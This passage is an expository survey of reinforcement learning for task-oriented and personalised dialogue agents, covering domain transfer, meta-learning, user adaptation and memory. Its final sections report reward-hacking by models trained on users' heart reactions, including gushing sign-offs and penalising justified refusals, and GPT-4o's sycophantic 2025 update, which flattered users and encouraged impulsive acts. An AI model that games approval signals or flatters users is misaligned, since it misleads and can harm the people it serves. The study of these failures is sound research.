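An ordinary DQN adapts poorly when a new slot is added. By then, its $\epsilon$-greedy rule usually picks random actions on only a few percent of turns, so the DQN rarely tries the actions for that slot.

The Bayesian DQN of Lipton and colleagues explores most where it knows least. An ordinary network has one number for each weight. The Bayesian network has a normal distribution for each weight, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$. Training adjusts these to minimise

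$$\text{KL}\big[q(w\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(w)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big]$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution over the weights $w$, $\theta$ stands for all the means and spreads, $p(w)$ is the broad distribution the network starts from, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. The first term holds the weights near their starting distribution, and the second pulls them toward values that fit the data. As data accumulates, the second term dominates.

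Before each action, the agent draws one value for every weight and picks the action with the highest $Q$ value under that draw. Suppose it estimates that asking for the city is worth 20, give or take 1, and that asking about a newly added slot is worth 15, give or take 10. If the two estimates vary independently, the new question has the higher value in about 31% of draws. If experience then narrows its estimate to 15, give or take 1, the agent almost never chooses it. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent with 39 actions and $\epsilon = 0.05$ would try the new question at random about once in 800 turns, and would keep trying it just as often after learning that it was useless.

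Lipton and colleagues started their movie agents with eight slots, including the film, the city and the number of people. After 40 rounds of 50 simulated dialogues each, they added a slot every ten rounds until round 200. Each addition gave the network new inputs and new actions. In the ordinary DQN, the new weights started at zero. In the Bayesian network, they had a mean of zero and the same spread as at the start of training, so the agent was unsure about the new slot but no less sure about the old ones.

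In 10,000 simulated test dialogues, averaged over five training runs, the DQN succeeded 35.0% of the time, while four versions of the Bayesian network succeeded 67% to 71% of the time. The best version also received a bonus for surprising experiences, but the same bonus raised the ordinary DQN only to about 37%. Two other ways of exploring did worse than random actions. The Bayesian agents also succeeded more often during training. Because the task becomes harder every ten rounds, a flat learning curve in this experiment means the agent is improving.

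Both kinds of agent finished with higher success rates than when they had every slot from the start, in half as many dialogues. Starting with a small task may have helped, though the two tests may not cover exactly the same slots.

Lipton and colleagues then had people talk to agents saved before and after the extension. At round 40, both kinds of agent succeeded about 45% of the time. At round 200, the Bayesian agent had a significantly higher success rate and better ratings. But the agents had learned the new slots entirely in simulation, and the trial included no hand-written agent, so it can't show that extending a domain with RL takes less effort than adding rules.

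### Pooling data from several domains

In *Dialogue manager domain adaptation using Gaussian process reinforcement learning*, Gašić, Mrkšić and colleagues (2016) studied whether dialogues about one subject help an agent with another. They used GP-SARSA, the algorithm in the PyDial benchmark that has no neural network. GP-SARSA estimates the value of an action from similar situations it has already encountered. To learn about hotels from restaurant dialogues, it needs a measure of similarity that works across both.

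Some slots, such as price range and area, exist in both domains and compare directly. Gašić and colleagues paired off the rest, so that the type of food corresponded to whether a hotel allows dogs. They then trained a *generic* policy on equal numbers of restaurant and hotel dialogues. The success rates below average ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 simulated dialogues per domain:

| Training dialogues | Restaurants | Hotels |
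|---|---|---|
| 250 from the tested domain | 60.0% | 62.1% |
| 250 from each domain | 67.4% | 70.0% |
| 500 from the tested domain | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| 2,500 from the tested domain | 83.0% | 84.9% |
| 2,500 from each domain | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| 5,000 from the tested domain | 86.7% | 87.5% |

The generic policy beat a specialised policy trained on half as much data. It did about as well as one trained on the same amount, so a restaurant dialogue was nearly as useful as a hotel dialogue for learning about hotels. However, the domains are similar, because both involve searching for a venue in San Francisco and they share three of the six slots that users can specify.

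A generic policy can also be the starting point for training a specialist policy, which is domain transfer as defined above. In simulation, starting from even the worst of the ten generic policies made early learning much better than starting from scratch. The best policy rose from 85.4% to 89.6% on restaurants after 50,000 more dialogues in that domain.

Gašić and colleagues repeated the comparison with callers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The policy that started from a generic one did significantly better than the one that learned from scratch, and it avoided the poor early conversations. But the generic policy had already trained on 5,000 simulated dialogues, while the other had no prior training, so the benefit may come as much from simulation as from sharing data between domains.

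### A committee of policies

With very different domains, a single pooled policy is less attractive. Gašić and colleagues instead gave each domain its own policy and let all of them contribute to every decision. Each policy $i$ supplies an estimate $Q_i$ of an action's value and a variance $V_i$, which is large when it has seen little relevant data. With $M$ policies, the combined estimate $Q$ and its variance $V$ are

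$$\frac{1}{V}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{V_i}-\frac{M-1}{k},\qquad Q=V\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{Q_i}{V_i}$$

where $k$ is the variance before any data. All the policies start from the same assumptions, and the subtraction stops the formula from counting those assumptions $M$ times. If $k$ is 10, a restaurant policy that estimates 10 with variance 1 and a laptop policy that estimates 4 with variance 4 combine to about 9.6. The confident policy dominates.

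The committee matches slots between domains automatically. It ranks each domain's slots by how much their values vary in the database, because asking for the area is pointless if every restaurant is in the center. It then pairs slots of equal rank, such as a laptop's drive size and the meal a restaurant suits. A person still has to sort the slots into three broad classes first.

Each committee below covered restaurants, hotels and one of two laptop domains, with 250 training dialogues per domain:

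| Tested on | Own 250 dialogues | One pooled policy | Committee | 750 dialogues from the tested domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 68.2% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 77.0% |
| Laptops, 6 slots | 72.6% | 79.4% | 83.0% | 80.4% |
| Laptops, 11 slots | 67.6% | 70.9% | 77.1% | 77.3% |

The committee scored eight to ten points higher than a policy trained only on its own domain's data, and did about as well as if all 750 dialogues had come from the tested domain. With 2,500 dialogues per domain, the gain shrank to about three to four points. Gašić and colleagues then trained a committee and a laptop-only policy from scratch with human callers, three times each, and the committee consistently earned more reward in the laptop domain. Neither had trained in simulation, so this is better evidence for sharing across domains than the trial with a generic starting point.

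Adding a domain to a working committee of policies was harder. With no laptop data, two partly trained policies for restaurants and hotels succeeded in 39.9% of dialogues in the eleven-slot laptop domain and took more than 16 turns per dialogue. After 250 laptop dialogues, success rose to 62.2%. A policy that learned from 250 laptop dialogues alone reached 67.6% in the table, although the two experiments divided the reward differently. The older policies seem to have helped the new one little, but their own performance didn't drop, and success on restaurants rose slightly, from 70.2% to 73.5%.

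### Moving a neural policy

A deep RL policy is harder to transfer to a new domain than a Gaussian process policy. According to *AgentGraph* (2019), this is because domains with different slots have different states and actions, so a network built for one doesn't fit another. *AgentGraph* gives every slot a small network with the same weights, which can be used from the start on slots from any domain.

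Ilievski, Musat and colleagues (2018), in *Goal-Oriented Chatbot Dialog Management Bootstrapping with Transfer Learning*, used a simpler method. They built a DQN with inputs and actions for both domains, trained it in one, and copied the weights for the shared slots and actions into a new network for the other. They tested transfer from movie booking to restaurant booking, which share some slots, and from restaurant booking to tourist information, which has all the restaurant slots and a few more. The second case is domain extension in a single step.

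They trained the new agents on between 5 and 120 user goals, repeated each experiment 100 times, and tested on 32 goals the agents had not seen. The averages over all training sizes were:

| New domain | Goals | Without transfer | With transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, after movies | training | 30% | 50% |
| Restaurants, after movies | test | 25% | 30% |
| Tourist information, after restaurants | training | 40% | 85% |
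| Tourist information, after restaurants | test | 22% | 80% |

Transfer helped a lot when the new domain contained the old one, but very little when the two only overlapped. Agents with transfer also learned five to ten times faster. Transfer alone did better than starting an untrained network on successful example dialogues, though in many runs the agent with transfer alone never succeeded. Combining the two methods worked best. All the users were simulated and communicated in dialogue acts, so the agents never had to understand sentences. The designers also had to know the new domain's slots before training in the old one, so the method can't be used for unforeseen domains.

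Other researchers tried to remove this need for common slots. In *Cross-domain Dialogue Policy Transfer via Simultaneous Speech-act and Slot Alignment*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) learned which slots and dialogue acts correspond, so that a policy could move between systems that different companies had built with entirely different labels. *Domain Transfer in Dialogue Systems without Turn-Level Supervision* (2019) applied RL to state tracking, using policy gradient to adapt a tracker trained in one domain to another with feedback only on whole dialogues. The adapted tracker was more accurate than the original in almost every pair of domains, though not from restaurants to attractions.

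### Learning to learn quickly

Xu, Peng and colleagues (*Meta Dialogue Policy Learning*, 2020) combined shared representations with *meta-learning*, which trains a network to adapt after a few updates. They trained on four MultiWOZ domains (attractions, restaurants, taxis and hospitals) and adapted to hotels, trains and police.

Their network, DTQN, represents each domain, dialogue act and slot by a list of numbers that it learns and reuses everywhere. "Start time" therefore has the same representation for a taxi and a train. Meta-learning then works in two steps. For each training domain $k$, the network takes a trial update from its current weights $\theta$:

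$$\theta_k=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_k(\theta)$$

It then changes the original weights so that the updated versions would do better:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_k L_k(\theta_k)$$

Here $L_k$ is the Q-learning loss in domain $k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. This training favors initial parameters from which the network can learn quickly over ones that already perform well.

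In the new domains the agents had 1,000 turns of data, about 100 dialogues and a tenth of the amount used for training. Police requests were so easy that an ordinary DQN completed all of them from scratch. The other success rates, over 2,000 simulated dialogues, were:

| Agent | Trained on other domains first | Hotel | Train | Hotel plus other domains | Train plus other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
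| DQN | no | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| DTQN | no | 53.9% | 61.0% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| DQN | yes | 36.0% | 32.2% | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| DTQN | yes | 62.7% | 82.7% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| DTQN with meta-learning | yes | 61.9% | 87.5% | 11.5% | 19.3% |

Most of the gain on single domains came from the shared representation. DTQN with no earlier training beat an ordinary DQN that had trained on four other domains. Earlier training added 9 points for hotels and 22 for trains, and meta-learning then added 5 points for trains and nothing for hotels. Meta-learning helped more when a request covered several domains. Even so, the best agent completed only 15% of those requests on average, compared with 80% in the domains it had trained on.

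Before the agents adapted to the new domains, such as hotels and trains, someone had already written rules for them. Xu and colleagues filled the agents' memory with dialogues from a rule-based agent written for MultiWOZ, and these dialogues made up about half of the adaptation data for requests that cover several domains.

### Same domain, noisier users

An agent may also meet new conditions in a domain it knows. Casanueva and colleagues tested this by training policies when the system understood the user perfectly and testing them when it misunderstood 30% of the time, and the reverse. The figures are average rewards over the three PyDial domains:

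| Policy | Trained clean, tested noisy | Trained and tested noisy | Trained noisy, tested clean | Trained and tested clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA | −9.2 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| DQN | 1.2 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| eNAC | 5.1 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

GP-SARSA, the best learned policy on average when training and testing conditions matched, lost most of its reward when tested with noise it had not been trained on, as did DQN. The actor-critic method eNAC lost almost nothing, so the loss depends on the algorithm. Training with noise was safer, since DQN trained on noisy input did as well on clean input as DQN trained on clean input. The hand-written policy earned a reward of 6.9 with noise and 12.7 without, more than any learned policy in the table.

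In 2022, Kwan and colleagues still listed domain adaptation and meta-learning as directions for future work. They observed that two domains may share no actions or may use different names for the same ones, and that most studies had transferred a policy from one domain to just one other. They wanted more work on learning from several domains at once.

### Agents that read the rules

Large language models let builders adapt an agent to a new domain by writing instructions, because the models' inputs and outputs are ordinary text and fit any domain. In the τ²-bench setup that *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes, the instructions contain the company's rules and a list of the available tools.

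Conversational agents can already handle new domains to a useful degree without any training in them. In *τ²-Bench*, GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks, but its success rate was close to zero on telecom tasks that needed more than seven actions. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes some newer models as nearly saturating the benchmark, although their scores fell on harder, automatically generated tasks with a wider range of tool use.

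These scores come mainly from general training on huge amounts of text. Developers usually also apply RL to a commercial model before release, so researchers can't tell from its score in a new domain how much RL contributed. To find out, they have to train a model by RL in some domains and compare it with the original in others. Holding back some tasks from the same domain is not enough. *Beyond Corrected Actions*, for instance, tests on 60 held-out airline and retail tasks, which is a sensible check against memorised answers, but the agent can practise on other tasks from both domains.

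### Does reinforcement learning carry over?

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran the most systematic test. They trained two Qwen2.5 models by GRPO in each of five environments and tested every trained model in all five. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA requires answering questions with a search engine, TextCraft involves making items in a game, ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. None involves a conversation with a customer, but all require many steps of action and feedback. The scores for the model with 7 billion weights were:

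| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

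The top row shows the model's scores before this training. RL raised them by an average of 41 points in the environment where the model was trained (in bold) and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model, with 3 billion weights, gained 51 and 3.3 points. In 20 tests of the larger model in unfamiliar environments, scores rose in 15 and fell in five.

Practice in one environment occasionally changes performance in another. Practice on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, which Xi and colleagues attribute to better search queries, a skill both environments need. Practice on BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, apparently because the model came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions at every step, which WebShop doesn't provide. Transfer is limited by the environment rather than by task difficulty, since a model that trained only on easy WebShop tasks improved from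 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones.

Evidence from customer service is more limited. The MUA-RL experiments produced a 3.5-point gain in telecom, almost the same as the average gain that Xi and colleagues found. Modecrua and colleagues report 32.0% in telecom for an agent trained on airline tasks. They also report 77.4% in retail, but they describe retail as a training domain in one place and an unseen domain in another, so that figure can't show whether the agent adapted to a new domain.

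*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for service agents tested on τ²-bench without training data from its domains. RL improved their use of tools, and the 7-billion-weight model became 6.1 points better at passing on the information that retail customers needed. Supervised training helped little and lowered a 14-billion-weight model's retail success from 44.7% to 43.9%. Similarly, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that supervised training before RL kept models from forgetting other skills but weakened them in domains that the supervised data did not cover.

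*Paying Less Generalization Tax* also examines which training environments improve performance in other domains. Realism mattered less than expected. Training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, prepared a model for simulated science experiments better than training on the more realistic household tasks of ALFWorld. The environments that transferred best gave the model more information to process at each step and required longer plans. Step-by-step reasoning during RL was also important for performance in other domains, even when it didn't help in the training domain. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025) reports that an agent trained to use a code interpreter only on mathematics also improved on other kinds of reasoning problems. The tool and its format stayed the same, which probably helped.

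One reason gains stay local may be what RL teaches. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the next steps that a Qwen3 model and its RL-trained version chose in identical situations. The RL version chose the better step in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a grid game. After a deliberately inserted mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. From such positions, the RL version finished the coding task 38.5% of the time, against 22.9% for the original. The original model thus already chose good individual steps, and RL mainly taught it to recover from mistakes and keep going.

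When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns per conversation, the RL models' lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. A company that limits conversations to fewer turns than in training could lose much of the benefit, as GP-SARSA did when the noise level changed. Varying the limit during training made the gains more robust.

RL on language models seems to work much better when the new domain has data to train on. Xi and colleagues trained models in one environment and then a second, for all 20 ordered pairs of five environments. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for a model trained only on TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them, though models were more likely to forget ALFWorld and SearchQA.

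## Adapting to individual users

User adaptation means changing an agent's behavior to suit a particular person or type of person. The survey by Gao and colleagues comes closest to this subject when it describes chatbots with a persona and Microsoft's XiaoIce. Neither description includes a test of whether an agent adapts to the person it is talking to, so there was little evidence to support the hope that agents would adapt to "user behaviors".

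### Personas and turns per session

Neural chatbots that learn from many people's conversations tend to contradict themselves. If a user asks how old it is, such a chatbot may answer 23 one time and 40 the next, because people of both ages appear in the data. A persona model that Jiwei Li and others published in 2016 reduces this problem with *speaker embeddings*. The network learns a list of numbers for each speaker in its training data, much as it does for each word, and speakers who talk alike end up with similar lists. When it writes a reply, it updates its running summary $h$ at every word:

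$$h_k = \text{RNN}(h_{k-1},\, e_k,\, v)$$

Here $e_k$ is the embedding of the current word and $v$ is the embedding of one chosen speaker. If the designer chooses a speaker called Rob, the chatbot answers every user as Rob would. Choosing another speaker changes the chatbot's character, but the formula does not include the user's own tastes or habits.

Another version of the model in Li's paper adds a second embedding for the person addressed, which brings it closer to adapting to individual users. But it needs training conversations from that person, and both versions learned from recorded conversations, without RL.

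Microsoft tunes XiaoIce for the expected number of conversation turns per session over the long run, but this average over all users can rise without any adaptation to individuals. Suppose half the users talk for 30 turns with a joking chatbot and 10 with a serious one, while the other half talk for 14 and 24. A chatbot that jokes with everyone averages 22 turns and one that is always serious averages 17, so tuning a single policy for the average would make the chatbot joke with everyone. Only a chatbot that suited its manner to each user would average 27. Gao and colleagues don't compare XiaoIce with a version that treats everyone alike, so its popularity isn't evidence of how much it adapts.

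### Starting from other people's conversations

A few researchers had tested using RL to adapt agents to individual users before the survey appeared. One person rarely talks to an agent often enough to train it from scratch, so the researchers started with data from other users.

In *Knowledge transfer between speakers for personalised dialogue management*, Casanueva, Hain and colleagues (2015) studied a system that lets people with dysarthria, a speech impairment, control devices such as a television by voice. The system recognizes 36 commands. After each one, the agent either acts on what it heard or asks the user to repeat it. The agent loses 1 point for asking, gains 10 for the right action and loses 10 for a wrong one. If it is 70% sure, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. Because points received a turn later are multiplied by a discount factor of 0.95,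 asking is better only if the repetition would leave the agent more than about 76% sure. Whether it would depends on how well the speech recognizer understands the user, so the best policy varies between speakers.

Casanueva and colleagues estimated action values with a Gaussian process and multiplied its usual measure of similarity between situations by a term for how alike two speakers are:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert s-s'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

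The vectors $s$ and $s'$ describe the two speakers. When they were based on the sound of the speakers' speech, $\ell^2$ was 8, so experience with a speaker at a squared distance of 8 from the user counted 61% as much as the user's own, and experience with a speaker at a squared distance of 32 counted 14% as much.

Casanueva and colleagues tested this on six simulated users, modeled on recordings of people whose speech was moderately or very hard to understand. Each user had four versions of the speech recognizer, adapted to between 0 and 500 of the speaker's words. Weighting other speakers' data by how similar their voices sounded helped more than weighting it by human ratings of intelligibility. Taking data only from the most similar speakers worked better than picking speakers at random. But the best results came from taking some data from every speaker and weighting it by similarity, probably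 because this covered more situations. They left tests with real users to future work.

Similarity is harder to measure when people differ in how they behave rather than how they sound. Genevay and Laroche (2016), in *Transfer Learning for User Adaptation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found a way to avoid measuring it. Their agent and a simulated user agree on an appointment from 30 time slots, and the reward is the slot's value to both of them, discounted by 0.9 for each turn. They trained one policy with each of five simulated users, for 5,000 dialogues each, and then tried all five policies on five new users. The first four new users accept only their favorite slots, and user E accepts proposals at random. The scores are average returns, with the best for each user in bold:

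| New user | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.12 | 4.75 | **5.38** | 2.72 | 2.70 |
| B | **4.57** | 2.29 | 3.22 | 2.34 | 2.28 |
| C | **4.64** | 4.48 | 3.87 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| D | 4.84 | 6.31 | **6.41** | 3.60 | 3.73 |
| E | 3.80 | 4.76 | 4.32 | **5.10** | 5.07 |
| Average | 4.59 | 4.52 | 4.64 | 3.17 | 3.16 |

The best single policy averages 4.64. Giving each new user the most suitable of the five policies raises the average to 5.22, so adaptation improves the average by up to 12% here. It helps with user B, for example, because the recognizer's confidence score doesn't indicate whether it heard B correctly, and only policy 1 had learned with a user like that.

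An agent meeting a new user doesn't know which policy is best. Genevay and Laroche treat the choice as a *bandit problem*, like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. The agent tries each policy for one dialogue and then repeatedly picks the policy $k$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_k + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_k}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_k$ is the average return of policy $k$ so far, $n$ is the number of dialogues held, $n_k$ is the number that used policy $k$, and $\rho$ controls how much the agent explores. The square root is large for policies the agent has rarely tried, which makes the agent more likely to try them again. After 50 dialogues, the agent keeps the best policy and retrains it on dialogues from both the new user and the old one, using the old user's only for situations that have not yet come up with the new user.

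Over the first 1,000 dialogues, this method averaged 5.24, compared with 4.98 for learning from scratch and 5.15 for choosing the old user by behavioral similarity. Most of the advantage came at the beginning. Genevay and Laroche did not test one policy trained on all five old users together, which a company would probably use instead. The amount of data is also unrealistic for one person, since someone who made an appointment every day would need seven weeks for the first 50 dialogues and almost three years for 1,000. *Online learning and transfer for user adaptation in dialogue systems* extends the method to large numbers of old users by grouping them into clusters and trying one representative from each.

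### Remembering a coffee order

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used data from a Chinese coffee delivery service in *Personalizing a Dialogue System with Transfer Reinforcement Learning*. The data covered 2,185 conversations with 72 real customers from July 2015 to April 2016. Each customer had to specify the type of coffee, its temperature, the cup size and the address.

Their agent, PETAL, estimates the value of a reply as the sum of a general part and a personal one:

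$$Q = Q_{\text{general}} + w\sum_{j=1}^{4} P_u(c_j)\,\delta_j$$

$P_u(c_j)$ is the learned probability that customer $u$ wants option $c_j$ that the reply proposes, such as a latte. $\delta_j$ is 1 if the customer has not yet settled that item and 0 otherwise. All customers share the general part and the weight $w$, which together have about 85,000 parameters. The personal part has fewer than 100 parameters per customer, so the agent can learn it from a few conversations.

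The reward encourages guessing only when the agent knows the customer well enough. The agent gains 0.3 if the customer accepts a suggestion and loses 0.2 if they decline it. Ignoring the turns that a good guess saves, guessing raises the expected reward when the chance of being right is above 40%. In one example, a customer asks for a cup of coffee. For a version without the personal part, trained on all customers' data, the top-scoring reply has the wrong address. PETAL's top-scoring reply is "Same as before?", followed by the customer's usual drink and the correct address.

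Mo and colleagues trained the general part of PETAL on 52 frequent customers and adapted it to each of the other 20. They tested it on 108 later conversations by asking whether it ranked the human seller's reply above ten random ones. PETAL did better than six other learning methods. The customers were real, but none of them talked to the agent, and a random reply is often easy to rule out. In a second test, the agent talked to five simulated customers who followed their usual preferences 80% of the time. After 20 training conversations with each customer, it had the highest success rate and the shortest dialogues. Neither test compared PETAL with the obvious alternative, a hand-written rule that offers the customer's last order again.

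The PyDial benchmark models a type of user rather than individuals. Its "unfriendly" simulated users volunteer little beyond what the agent asks for. With them, the best learned policy's success rate was about ten points lower on San Francisco restaurants and about one point lower in the other two domains. Each agent was trained and tested with the same type of user, so these results show how well RL handles terse users after training with them, but not whether an agent can adapt when it first meets one.

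### Adapting within one conversation

An agent that meets each person only once has to adapt during that conversation. Tang and Shang (2025), in *AURA*, describe a chatbot that surveys students about campus life and uses RL to choose its follow-up questions. After each reply, AURA goes through four steps:

1. *Score the reply.* The score is $Q = 0.20L + 0.20D + 0.35E + 0.25S$. $L$ measures length, with full marks at 29 words. $D$ counts first-person words such as "I" and "my", with full marks at three. $E$ is the strength of the emotion. $S$ is the share of three kinds of detail that the reply contains: who or what, when, and where.
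2. *Update the last question's value.* The change in score since the previous reply is the reward $r$. AURA moves the value of the question type it just used 30% of the way toward $r$.
3. *Classify the respondent.* There are five states, which depend on whether the score is low, medium or high and, at the two ends, whether it is rising.
4. *Choose the next question type.* AURA can ask for a specific example, ask for more detail, change the subject, acknowledge the reply, or simply invite the person to go on. It follows the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, with random choices 30% of the time. A language model then words the question.

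AURA's starting values come from 96 earlier conversations with a chatbot that did not learn. Each value is the share of cases in which a question type improved the next reply, multiplied by the average improvement. For respondents who kept giving poor replies, changing the subject had improved the next reply 80% of the time, by an average of 0.3815, so its starting value was 0.305. If a change of subject then improves the reply by 0.05, the value falls to 0.305 + 0.3 × (0.05 − 0.305) = 0.229. When the conversation ends, AURA discards what it has learned and starts the next person's conversation with the original values.

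Tang and Shang compared three versions of AURA with a baseline that chose question types at random, in the same proportions as the old chatbot. Each had 20 conversations of 15 exchanges. The p-values are for the improvement over the baseline in the first column.

| Version | Change in score, first to last reply | Score of last reply | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.006 | 0.465 | |
| AURA, 15% random choices | +0.087 | 0.538 | 0.078 |
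| AURA, 30% random choices | +0.070 | 0.582 | 0.044 |
| AURA, random choices falling from 40% to 5% | +0.034 | 0.517 | 0.345 |

The recommended version, with 30% random choices, scored 0.076 higher than the baseline on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.044). Tang and Shang did not correct for making three comparisons, and none of the versions had a p-value below about 0.017, as a standard correction would require. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being* (Tang, 2026) gives the gain as 0.12 with the same p-value, but 0.12 matches the difference in the last reply's score, and the p-value belongs to the gain of 0.076.

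The experiment also can't show that AURA adapted to individuals, because it didn't include a version that used the starting values without learning during the conversation. AURA's replies already averaged higher than the baseline's in the first five exchanges (0.542 compared with 0.493), before it had much to learn from. All three versions also asked for more detail about twice as often as the baseline, which Tang and Shang attribute to the starting values. A conversation of 15 exchanges allows only 14 updates to a table with 25 combinations of state and question type.

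All the respondents were students simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the same model that worded AURA's questions, and simulated students never abandon a survey. In the 96 earlier conversations, which involved real people, the median length was 2.5 exchanges, so many real respondents would leave before AURA had learned anything about them. A higher-scoring reply is also not necessarily more useful to a university. A three-word outburst with one "I" and an emotion strength of 0.9 scores 0.40, while a calm 15-word reply that gives the place, the time and the people involved, without first-person words, scores 0.35.

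### Remembering what a person prefers

Assistants based on large language models now adapt across conversations mainly by storing text about the user. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini extract facts and preferences from past conversations, and usually seem to add them to the model's input at the start of each new one. This needs no RL for each person, because the model reads the notes just as it reads a company's rules in a new domain.

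Models often fail to use information about a user from earlier conversations. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests whether they follow user preferences from long conversation histories. In open-ended writing, the task closest to ordinary use, many models did not recall and follow these preferences unless prompted. Even capable models did much worse when the history was longer or the user had only hinted at the preference. They also did poorly when they had to apply a preference to a new kind of situation.

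Assistants can also fail by using a preference at the wrong time. Someone who likes jokes in casual conversation probably doesn't want them in a letter to a tax office. *BenchPreS* (2026) gives models a writing task and a set of stored preferences, only some of which suit the recipient. Models that applied more of the suitable preferences also applied more of the unsuitable ones, which suggests that they differ in how readily they use preferences rather than in how well they distinguish the two kinds. Telling them to apply preferences only where appropriate reduced the use of unsuitable ones but did not eliminate it, and it made the models miss slightly more of the suitable ones. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) also tests whether assistants can decide when and how to use what they remember.

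According to *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), most earlier tests measure only whether a model can recall an isolated fact, although real users update, correct and withdraw what they have said. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) is a partial exception, with separate questions for changed facts and for preferences. A model passes a question about a changed fact only if it gives the new value.

RL could in principle teach a model when to use a memory, but it needs a reward that reflects good judgment, because personalization can strike people as unnecessary, distracting, flattering or intrusive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) takes a step toward such a reward. It collects users' preferences among replies that use the same memories in different ways, then uses them to train a reward model to assess whether and how a memory should influence the current reply.

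The users in that study judged individual replies, and the benchmarks score replies against prepared histories. Neither approach tests whether an assistant serves the same people better over months as it learns about them. Mo and colleagues used coffee orders that, unusually, recorded the same real customers over ten months, but those customers were talking to human sellers.

### Learning from users' reactions

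Companies with millions of users can also learn from how people react to replies. RLHF usually relies on paid annotators, whose priorities may differ from those of ordinary users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, instead trained on the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's AI chatbot.

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million messages, increasing the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict from the preceding conversation whether a reply would get one. They then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, using separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the best, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They weighted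 helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 throughout, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

Meta then assigned real users at random to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version without the heart reward, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. At one heart per 1,000 messages, a 28% rise is about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The experiment is strong evidence that RL changed how real users responded, but the model learned what users like on average rather than what each user likes.

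Part of the gain came from tone. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change in the replies was a more positive, "bubbly" style. Over-optimized models learned to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" because people often give hearts when they say goodbye. The reward model also sometimes penalized justified refusals, since people rarely like being refused. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety. The loss of helpfulness was small at a weight of 0.1 and larger at 0.3.

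Han and colleagues justify using hearts to measure satisfaction by noting that people who give more hearts on their first day are more likely to be active one to two weeks later. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active then. But 10 points is about a hundred times the average rate, and people may give hearts and come back because they already like the chatbot. Returning is also a measure of attachment, like XiaoIce's turns per session.

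Users often like the replies that help them achieve what they want, and Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated. But a helpful reply can be unwelcome when it tells users something they need to hear but don't want to. The coffee agent's reward was closer to measuring whether replies helped than whether users liked them, because most of it depended on the customer completing the order.

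OpenAI encountered this conflict on a much larger scale. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and on April 28 it began to withdraw it. On May 2, OpenAI wrote that the update had made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

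OpenAI partly blamed user feedback for the sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback and memory and more recent data. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It said user feedback can favor agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem. It also saw cases where stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

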